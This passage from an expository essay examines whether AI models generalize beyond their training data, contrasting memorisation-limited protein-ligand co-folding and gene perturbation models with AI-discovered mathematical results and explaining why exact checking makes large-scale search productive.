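A drug usually acts by fitting into a pocket in a protein, called a binding site. Drug designers mainly want to predict this fit for pockets and molecules that nobody has studied. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the protein's shape and the position of the small molecule, or ligand, together.

Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested co-folding models on Runs N' Poses, a collection of 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended, and measured how closely each structure resembled anything in that data. The models did well when the training data contained a similar ligand in a similar pocket, but their accuracy fell as the resemblance decreased. Many of the newly released structures were similar in shape to ones in the training data, so a test that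 relied on dates alone would have made the models look much better.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) changed the parts of a protein that hold a ligand in place, so that the ligand should no longer fit. The models often put it in the same position anyway. This suggests that the models had learned where such ligands usually go in such proteins, more than the forces that hold them there.

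Newer systems have made progress on unfamiliar protein pockets. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, reported that its latest system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of generalizing to new proteins and ligands. The company has not released the system, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis by similarity on it.

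Models that predict the effects of changing genes have faced a simpler challenge. Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a model that could predict the results would be valuable. Several groups have trained large models on measurements from millions of cells to do this.

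Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with very simple rules. For pairs of genes, the rule was to add up the effects of the two single changes:

*predicted effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B*

A simple rule predicts the effect of switching on two genes together by adding their separate effects. If switching on gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and switching on gene B lowers it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5. None of the seven models predicted the held-out pairs more accurately than this rule. The rule cannot discover interactions, because it assumes that the two genes do not affect each other's action. But the models were no better at finding pairs that do interact than a baseline that predicted no change.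 For single genes missing from the training data, no model consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average effect of the other genes.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) replies that common error measures are at fault. Most genes hardly respond to any given change, so a prediction close to the average scores well without identifying the few that do. With measures that give those genes more weight, some of the models beat the uninformative baselines. This objection is fair for comparisons with an average, but weaker for comparisons with the additive rule, which makes a different prediction for each pair.

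Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that data from other gene-switching experiments improved predictions, while general data on unaltered cells helped only slightly. A large and varied collection of unaltered cells can still contain little of the variation the task requires. ImageNet had the same limitation for the satellite models that Miller and colleagues tested.

### Discoveries in mathematics

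The strongest evidence that AI systems can go beyond known cases comes from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

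The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return as many, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a function passes a certain test at every point, another function of the same kind can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false when the function takes three or more numbers. To check a counterexample, one confirms that the function passes the test and that it gives the same output for two different inputs, so nothing can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

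On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

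These successes cannot come from memorized answers, and unlike the text-mining scores, they do not depend on an annotator's definition. A new theorem can still be in-domain for a model trained on most of the mathematical literature if its proof uses familiar methods. But specialists knew the same literature and had failed to solve these problems for decades.

### What checking and long search contribute

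Exact checking changes how good a system has to be. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. A system that makes a single attempt will almost certainly fail. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a program checks each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent*

A system can be wrong 999 times in a thousand and still make a discovery if checks identify the correct result. Such low average accuracy would be unacceptable in a hospital. Developers can also use the same checks in reinforcement learning.

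Search alone is not enough, however. If each attempt had a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, 5,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Tao's remark about brute force implies that the model was far better than chance at choosing what to try. In a long proof, it must also make many good choices in a row.

Elsewhere, checks are slower or less exact. A program that checks one candidate per second can check a thousand in 17 minutes, while a laboratory that needs a week for each and tests them one at a time would take 19 years. Biologists can shorten this by running many experiments at once, as they do in the gene-switching experiments, but they still cannot cover every combination.

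If right candidates are rare, a second model used to judge them can accept mostly wrong ones, even with a low error rate. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is right, and the model accepts every right candidate and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 candidates, it accepts 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, whereas an exact checker would accept only the 100 right ones. About 9 percent of the candidates the model accepts are right. Producing more candidates makes the list longer but leaves the share of errors the same.

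Text-mining results are easy to check, but only in part. When Tikk and colleagues trained the all-paths method on four corpora and tested it on AIMed, about seven in ten of the interactions it reported were wrong. A biologist can discard most of these by reading the sentences, but still needs an experiment to confirm that the proteins in the remaining ones interact as the papers report. For flu, the CDC's reports provided a delayed but useful check, which recalibration would have used. For sepsis, the outcome arrives within days, but the three definitions classify it differently.

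It is therefore uncertain how far the success in mathematics will extend. The poor results in biology came from different systems than the proofs did, so they do not show that missing checks are the obstacle. The models tested by Škrinjar and colleagues and by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier and learned from protein structures or cell measurements, while the proofs came from much newer language models. A clearer comparison would give the newer models biological questions whose answers are not yet known, record their predictions before the answers are found, and count every failure as well as every success.
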